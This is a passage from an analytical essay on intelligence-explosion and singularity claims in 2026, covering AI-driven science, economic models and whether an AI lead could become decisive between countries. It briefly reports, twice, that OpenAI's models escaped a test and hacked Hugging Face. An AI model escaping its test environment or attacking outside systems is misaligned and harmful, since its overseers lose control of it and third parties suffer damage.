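One result from the 2023 survey is slight evidence against an intelligence explosion. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI most over the previous decade, and that halving research effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers without more chips might help less than people expect. However, Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

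The surveys also have limited samples. The 2016 survey received replies from 352 people, 21% of those invited. All had published at one of two machine-learning conferences, and 82% worked in universities. Of the 352, 232 answered the question about the explosion argument. The 2024 survey drew on six conferences and journals, but only 10% of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The respondents know how AI works, but nothing suggests they are unusually good at forecasting.

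Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. The most commonly mentioned limit was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI.

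Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups may be biased. Company researchers see new models first, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. One PhD student said that people in universities who raise the subject risk being mocked as crackpots, and a company researcher thought that academics also feared losing funding.

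The interviews help explain why people disagree, but the proportions of participants holding each view are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The team invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". It then asked early participants to suggest others. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also defined an explosion as growth that sustains itself without people, which is a different criterion from technology advancing ten times faster.

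### The announcements of 2026

While researchers disagreed about an intelligence explosion, some leaders of AI companies said the singularity was already under way. In May, Hassabis ended Google's annual product presentation by saying that people were "at the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". He pointed to AI agents becoming useful, better coding, and faster work in parts of science and mathematics.

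This is a modest claim, since "foothills" implies that the singularity itself is still ahead. As of October, Hassabis still put AGI two or three years away, and his standard for it was high. He has suggested giving an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and testing whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. But he made the foothills remark at the end of more than two hours of product announcements, and Google benefits if customers see its products as steps towards something historic. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he used the phrase again in July, in a text proposing an American standards body for advanced AI, funded largely by the industry.

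ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July. He seems to have meant a long period of rapid change rather than an event. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he saw AI advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

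Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) points out that Altman did not claim OpenAI had built a system able to improve itself without limit. He had also predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. If he still believed this, he was announcing a singularity before the superhuman machines that are supposed to cause it existed.

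Altman had several reasons to sound confident. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and days earlier it had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He also used the podcast to criticise the "terrifying" visions of unnamed rivals. The hack is evidence that developers can lose control of particular AI agents, but not that technological progress as a whole has moved beyond prediction or control.

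Clark made the most carefully argued of these claims in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he said, defining it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He cited software, biology and robotics as well as mathematics. In his introduction to the published text, he wrote more cautiously of "the early stages of the singularity".

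Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 essay in support, but Vinge was describing progress driven by "greater-than-human intelligence". AI that beats most programmers and helps solve famous problems does not yet meet that description, and Anthropic says it has not built a system that can develop its successor without people. Clark dates that step to 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing, and it gains influence if governments take its warnings seriously. Clark acknowledged that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.

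Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, dismissed talk of a singularity as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. He has a commercial interest in dismissing it, because fear of uncontrollable machines could lead to rules that reduce demand for chips.

The share of researchers who agree that the singularity has begun depends on how it is defined. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, 22% thought AGI did, and only 6% thought superintelligence did. The poll defined self-improvement as involving less human involvement, whereas Anthropic defines it as involving no human involvement, so some of the 26% may agree with Anthropic about the facts.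 Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 26% figure.

The singularity had not begun by the end of 2026 if it is defined as requiring machine intelligence beyond the human level. Hassabis defines it as the present era, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that it had not begun. Clark's version is easier to test because he also predicted that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years.

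## Whether AI could replace a country's scientists and laboratories

Clark's prediction that all of science will speed up depends on AI supplying far more researchers than universities can train. In his October lecture he asked what it would mean "to be able to run hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Governments and companies could use AI on thousands of research problems at once instead of waiting years or decades for new scientists. He also described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American GDP grows about 9% a year, from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030.

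The third premise of the irrelevance claim is that machines would replace scientists and laboratories rather than aid them. Clark himself expects every human scientist to become "more important and powerful" by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts. But a scientist supervising a thousand of them in a 40-hour week could give each one only 2.4 minutes. The AI experts would have to do nearly all the work unsupervised, which makes it much less clear why they would need the scientist.

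### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI that can do researchers' thinking would probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years. If the century after 1925 had gone that fast, people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima.

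They start from the growth rates of early 2025. The computing used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends improved training more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability also falls about tenfold a year. The supply of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers of fixed ability could grow by

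10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold annual rise in AI's research effort is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. These growth rates don't show when AI's research effort will match that of people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades.

To work out how much research a century in a decade would take, they apply Jones's growth equation to the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Research effort that grows by 4% a year then raises productivity by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. To make that ten times faster, research effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years the total increase would be

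21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620 times.

One conservative scenario covers the decade after AI matches human research effort. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by then and that there is no software feedback loop. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold and the chip supply doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. This is calculated to bring more than 300 years of progress. Even if research effort doubled each year instead, it would pass the 620-fold mark.

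The calculation so far assumes that thinking is the only input. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. They say that even slow AI progress would produce ten-billion-fold growth, although their own table gives ten-million-fold, which is still a thousand times the increase they require.

The size of the allowance is a guess, however, and the results depend heavily on it. When they model equipment explicitly, they give labour a 70% share of research and assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same share but an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking and a fixed stock of equipment would multiply total research effort by at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, far less than the initial 21.5-fold jump.

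In a footnote, they also try a formula in which some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The 13-fold speed-up also applies only at the end of the decade, when research effort peaks. The average over the ten years is about seven-fold, which gives 70 years of progress before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That would still be extraordinary, but much less than 300 years.

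### Time that thinking cannot shorten

Much research time goes into growing cells, following patients and building instruments rather than thinking. If a five-year project consisted of two years of thinking and three years of experiments, making the thinking instant would cut it to three years, only 1.67 times as fast. To run ten times as fast, the project would have to finish in six months, which would also require cutting the experimental time by five-sixths.

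AI could probably do some of the work of a country's scientists and laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were what limited progress, it would be worth using AI labour equivalent to millions of years of human research to design the most useful ones. AI systems could also learn more from existing data, and robots could eventually take over the bench work.

Suppose a three-year research project consists of one year of bench work and two years of waiting, and better planning makes half of the experiments unnecessary. That leaves six months of bench work and a year of waiting. Robots working all 168 hours of the week, instead of 40, would cut the bench work to about six weeks. The project would then take 13 or 14 months, about 2.7 times as fast, and nearly all of that time would be waiting.

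Running experiments side by side helps only when the design of one doesn't depend on the result of another. A laboratory can test twenty doses of a drug in mice at once, but it needs those results before it can sensibly choose a dose for people.

Simulation could remove some of the waiting in fields where people know enough to build a reliable one. A related success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has predicted more than 200 million of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century, many of them with X-ray sources at national laboratories. The laboratories that measured them had put the results in a public database in a standard form, which few fields have done as thoroughly.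 MacAskill and Moorhouse add that experiments still reveal details that AlphaFold does not, including some essential to how drugs work.

Other delays are administrative. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the results of the final trial, possibly in part because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. However capable AI became, the government would still have to change that rule to shorten the wait.

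### Mathematics, materials and medicine

The effect of instant thinking therefore varies enormously between fields. Here are three invented five-year projects:

| Field | Thinking | Everything else | Speed-up if thinking is instant | Speed-up if half of everything else also goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.75 years | 0.25 years | 20 times | 40 times |
| Materials science | 2 years | 3 years | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
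| Medicine | 0.5 years | 4.5 years | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |

In mathematics, the work beyond producing a proof is mostly other people checking it. In materials science, a computer can propose a new compound in seconds, but a laboratory has to make it and test it, for example by checking whether a battery that contains it still works after a thousand charges. In medicine, trials take most of the time.

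MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, the world could get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and areas that rely on simulation. That may be true of the average, but it does not support the third premise. Patients would still need new drugs, which advances in mathematics could not replace, so the country would need its hospitals and medical laboratories as much as before.

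Robots might matter soonest in materials science. Clark says that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, and expects this to speed up work on batteries and fuel cells. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists then argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of them was really new. The robots saved time on mixing and heating powders, but identifying the products still required people who knew the chemistry.

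### Hundreds of proofs to check

Mathematics should be the easiest field for AI to take over, and in autumn 2026 it produced the most striking results. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

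A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These numbers don't establish an error rate, because nobody had fully checked the rest. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof.

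Computing 372 results at three hours each would take about 1,100 hours. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each group of results, one person would need 14 years to check them all.

At least one important result has held up so far. OpenAI's model produced a proof of a new limit on the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, or square tables of numbers, which is the basic operation of modern AI. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps in the best known method grew roughly as *n*^2.37, and the new proof lowers the exponent to 2.25. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it. The exponent describes growth as the tables become arbitrarily large, so the result may not speed up any computation people actually run.

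It is less clear how much the model did by itself. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. His caution is sensible because the third premise depends on whether the machine needs an expert to guide it.

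### A proof that its author does not understand

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians consider it the most important unsolved problem. Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The proof fills about 175,000 files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

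Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that were beyond his expertise. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he admits he does not yet fully understand the proof, and that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

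The proof had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone must also check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If the code defined Riemann's function incorrectly, for example, it could correctly prove something about a different function. Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis*, a weaker source, says early outside checks found that the main statements use Lean's standard definitions.

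James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The proof is therefore probably right, but it has not been peer reviewed. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. That timing is a reason to be wary of the publicity, but it doesn't affect whether the code is correct.

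AI is making some of the checking easier too. In September, Claude turned the proof of Fermat's last theorem into 13 million lines of computer-checked code in 11 days, according to Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared from Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. TechRadar reports that several people soon used AI to find possible problems in it.

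Understanding a proof is harder to automate than checking it, because a person has to do the understanding. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. That seems too harsh if the proof is correct, since other people can now study it. But mathematicians mostly want to know *why* the hypothesis is true, so that they can use the ideas elsewhere. A country will need good number theorists to get those ideas out of the 175,000 files, which makes this an unusually clear case of absorptive capacity, at least until a machine can explain its proofs as well as it can find them.

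### An enzyme system and a trial with novices

In biology, the best-known claim of 2026 concerns a possible new gene-editing system. Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory in the spring and published early results in September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

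Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes a search in which about 950 AI agents went through a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein.

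Human scientists did all the experiments. The system's function is still unknown, although the first tests suggest it might be programmable, like CRISPR. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic.

The credit is also in dispute. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen says that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group's findings reached the agents, the search was much less of a discovery than it seemed. The match alone does not prove that they did, because a team at Stanford also independently described a comparable system. Either way, Claude's 950 agents depended on DNA sequences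 that people had collected and put in a database.

The history of CRISPR shows how much work usually remains after an initial discovery. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and had worked out how to use CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place by 2012. Regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. The 21-hour search corresponds to the first of these steps. AI could plausibly have saved many of the first 25 years, when few people knew the repeats were worth studying. It would have saved less of the next 11 years, which included developing a treatment and following patients to see whether it was safe.

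*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI can supply practical skill. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of virology tasks, some with access to the AI models of mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the main series, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

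The trial is fairly good evidence that a chatbot could not turn a beginner into a laboratory technician in 2025, but weaker evidence about smaller benefits, because so few people in either group finished. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 69% to 55%, but that difference could be due to chance. The models were also more than a year behind those of late 2026, and trained scientists might get more out of them than novices did. The trial also provides no evidence about robots, which would not need to teach a beginner.

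### What gets cheaper and what gets scarce

So far, the third premise looks much stronger for thinking than for laboratory work. Searching data, finding proofs and writing code take much less work with AI. Bauschard gives the example of an Anthropic engineer who in September split a 270-digit number into its prime factors, a long-standing challenge in cryptography. Claude adapted decades-old software to run on graphics processors, which would once have needed a specialist. But the calculation still took ten days on up to 2,048 processors.

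With AI, a country that employs many people mainly to analyse data or write scientific software may need fewer of them, or get far more from the same number. Which happens depends on how many worthwhile questions researchers have not had time to study. In mathematics there seem to be plenty, and OpenAI's model produced something publishable on hundreds of them.

Making ideas easier to generate can also make the resources for testing them more valuable. If each of Claude's 20 leads needed a month of work by a laboratory team, a search that took less than a day would keep one team busy for 20 months. A country with more teams, instruments and tissue samples could follow up more leads. This is the economists' weak-link argument applied to laboratories, and it fits Anthropic's conclusion that it needed its own laboratory even though it has some of the world's best AI.

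AI would not make everything in an existing laboratory more valuable. It could send thousands of experiments to an instrument that runs automatically day and night, but not to one that needs a skilled operator. Poorly labelled old data might be worth little, while a hospital system with forty years of consistent patient records could have data that no amount of computing can recreate.

The advantage might not last either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories, power stations and more robots with little human help. In one of their examples, automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them worked on expansion. With three-quarters of them doing so, the number doubles about every two and a half years and grows tenfold in about eight. If robots could build laboratories at a similar rate, a country's existing buildings and instruments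 would give it a head start of only several years.

People who can verify results are harder to plan for, because they usually learn by doing the work that AI is taking over. A number theorist learns to judge proofs by trying for years to find them, and a chemist usually learns to spot misidentified compounds by making such mistakes. If universities stopped teaching these skills because machines were faster, nobody would notice a shortage for a decade or more, since people who trained before 2026 would still be checking the results.

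## Whether a lead in AI would outweigh every other country's research

The fourth premise of the irrelevance claim is that whoever has the better machines will gain a lead that no other country's research can offset. A country could keep its laboratories, and the people able to check a machine's results, and still fall too far behind a country with better machines to catch up.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination" a *decisive strategic advantage*. He thought a single project was more likely to get one if the takeoff was fast, because rivals would have no time to catch up. The fourth premise requires less. A leader could make other countries' research pointless without dominating anyone, for instance by selling better drugs than their laboratories could develop. A country might also be sure to lose any war against the leader and still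 need its own agricultural scientists.

### From the Gulf War to a century per decade

The best-known military version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He argues that billions of automated scientists would make a century's advances in military technology in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. He uses that war as an example of a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

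If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thinks that even a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

But this conversion applies to inventions, not to weapons in service. The coalition had spent years building its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that stage, so his argument depends on much more than intelligent machines. It is also hard to judge from the Gulf War what technology alone can do. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons worked so well partly because Iraqi troops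 were badly trained.

In *AI and International Security* (6 February 2026), Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Josh Achiam of OpenAI ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack only as long as enemies cannot find them. They write that no country is prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

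That phrase is not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates, and they note that researchers have made very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They describe one case close to the fourth premise. If AI that accelerates science needs far more computing power than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries could "risk military irrelevancy" without some kind of international agreement. If it turns out to be cheap, the danger is instead that small groups could develop destabilising weapons.

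### What a lag of four months is worth

Suppose that a follower does everything the leader does, but four months later. How far behind it is depends on how fast the leader is moving:

| Leader's capability doubles every | Follower's capability, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 6% (one-sixteenth) |

As long as the doubling time stays the same, a follower that is half as capable as the leader today will still be half as capable in ten years. If the lag is constant, the percentage gap grows only if progress accelerates. The gap shrinks if progress slows down, and if the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower gets there four months later.

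Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case. In Bostrom's example, people keep adding a constant effort to the machine's own, and the equation given earlier puts its ability after *t* months at

1 ÷ (2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1)

times the starting level, which reaches infinity at 18 months. A follower four months behind is about two-thirds as able as the leader when the leader has doubled its starting ability. When the leader reaches a thousand times its starting ability, just before month 18, the follower is just short of month 14 and has reached only about six times.

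The fourth premise compares the leader with all other countries together. The United States does about 29% of the world's research. Suppose that AI multiplies the research each country already does, and that everyone else is four months behind the United States. If capability doubles every four months, the others get half the American multiplier, and the ratio of American research to the rest is

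29 : 71 ÷ 2, or 29 : 35.5.

The rest of the world would still do more research than the United States. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is

29 : 71 ÷ 16, or about 29 : 4.4,

and the United States would do 6.5 times as much as everyone else combined. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so this might make American science only about three times as fast, using the exponent of 0.6 from the earlier example of Jones's growth equation. The premise therefore looks wrong at the present pace and fairly plausible after a large acceleration. If machines replaced researchers instead of multiplying their work, the 29% would matter less than how many chips each country had.

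### RAND's simulation of two blocs

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American policy research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to work out when a temporary lead becomes permanent. His report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of countries, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (*x*), how widely their economies use it (*z*) and how much hardware they have to run it. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the two are equal.

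The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps follow the equations

d*x*/d*t* = *px* + *qz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ux* − *vz*.

Here *q* is how much a developer learns from wide use of its AI, *u* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *v* is how quickly a lead in use fades. The sign of *p* matters most. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if good AI helps to build better AI faster than the knowledge spreads to others.

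If *p* is positive, the lead always grows. If *p* is negative, the lead can still grow if *q* × *u* is larger than |*p*| × *v*. For example, if a fifth of each gap fades every year, then *p* = −0.2 and *v* = 0.2, so |*p*| × *v* = 0.04. If *q* and *u* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying. In this model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance.

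A hardware shortage slows the leader but does not necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use its AI more widely, learn from that use and become richer still.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment responds | Lead fades | Lead lasts, but stays below 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times as rich |
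|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, a leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the middle group, the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average. Making the head start eight times as long makes extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changes how often the lead fades, because that depends on the feedback.

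The table's results depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he says they are not a forecast. The 80% is therefore not the probability that a lead in AI will last. He drew *p* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the draws. A positive *p* means that AI improves itself faster than knowledge spreads, and most runs had this assumption built in. Those runs produced 96% of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps.

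The upper limit of 0.5 is also partly a guess. Sytsma took Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, then assumed that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would be unavailable to the follower. He had no data for *q* and *u*, which he let vary from 0 to 1.

The model has other simplifications that favour a lasting lead. In it, AI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, nobody loses control of it, and the two blocs do not trade. The strength of copying stays the same however large the gap becomes, though a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma acknowledges that in that case the gap would stop growing at some very large but finite size.

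He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One package of measures restricted the leader's chips and slowed its AI research and investment in hardware. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6% of the cases with self-reinforcing AI. Acting earlier worked better. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might find it very hard to cut off the leader's chip supply. The United States can restrict China's supply because it and its allies control much of the technology for making chips.

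### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the size of each economy instead of the quality of its AI. Once machines can do physical as well as mental work, a country can invest its output in more machines, which produce more output. Davidson expects growth to become hyperbolic, so that a large economy grows faster than a small one. Suppose that two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, follow the same equation and do not trade, and that the larger one is on course to reach infinity in year 10:

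| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the split would stay at 60 to 40 forever.

In RAND's model, even a tiny lead grows if the feedback is strong enough, but Davidson's argument requires the leader to have over half of world output. Otherwise the remaining countries could trade with one another and grow faster than the leader. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He presumably means that the ratio of American output to everyone else's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a 25% share would be 200%. One historical case is weak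 evidence for such a rise. However, the United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output, so a bloc could meet Davidson's condition without it.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines it might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling every year.

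The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. Instead of making each discovery themselves, other countries can take apart the leader's products, hire its staff, spy on it or train their own models on the output of its models. If the United States led, its own companies would help other countries catch up, because American AI would be most valuable in combination with workers and machines, most of which are abroad. If an American company sold its AI's advice to German factories, for example, the factories would build the new robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and he does not know whether any government would make that effort.

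Knowledge might also leak less once machines do the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Such secrecy would probably protect research methods better than products, which customers could still study. The argument also assumes that developers can easily stop AI systems from leaking secrets, which seems less safe since OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

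### How quickly others catch up

So far, followers have stayed close behind the leaders. In 2026, the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The length of tasks that models can handle has been doubling every four months, so a research institute's open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. That is a real disadvantage, but far too small to make the institute irrelevant.

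The true lag could be longer than four months. Developers of open models can learn from the output of closed ones, so they might fall further behind if the leaders stopped selling access. A company can also keep its best model to itself, as OpenAI did with the one that wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

A free model is also of limited use without chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a nation's power will depend on both the capability of its AI and the number of chips it has to run it. If a country has a tenth of the leader's chips and a model that does half as much work per chip, the leader has 20 times as much AI research effort. With the same allowance for duplicated work as before, the leader would make progress about six times as fast.

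The country that builds the best AI may also not be the one that uses it most. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest between the United States and China as an "AI diffusion marathon", in which what matters is how widely a country uses AI, rather than as a sprint to build human-level AI first. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish at least five races between the two countries, including the races to build AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and hospitals.

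A follower could benefit from AI sooner than the leader if it adopts new models faster. If the leader's hospitals take 18 months to adopt a new model, and the follower gets an equivalent model four months late but adopts it in nine, the follower's patients benefit five months sooner. Those five months would matter more if progress were faster. If capability doubled every month, they would amount to a 32-fold difference in capability.

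Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point about armed forces in an interview for Pruet and colleagues. He said AI's effect on them depends mainly on how well they assimilate it, and compared a military that cannot to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The diffusion argument is strong for hospitals and armies, which change slowly, but much weaker for a company that uses AI to improve AI, because the company can start using a new model the day training ends. If the company's lead grew large enough, it might outweigh any advantage other countries had in adoption. The argument also assumes that followers can still get good models.

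### What rivals and winners would do

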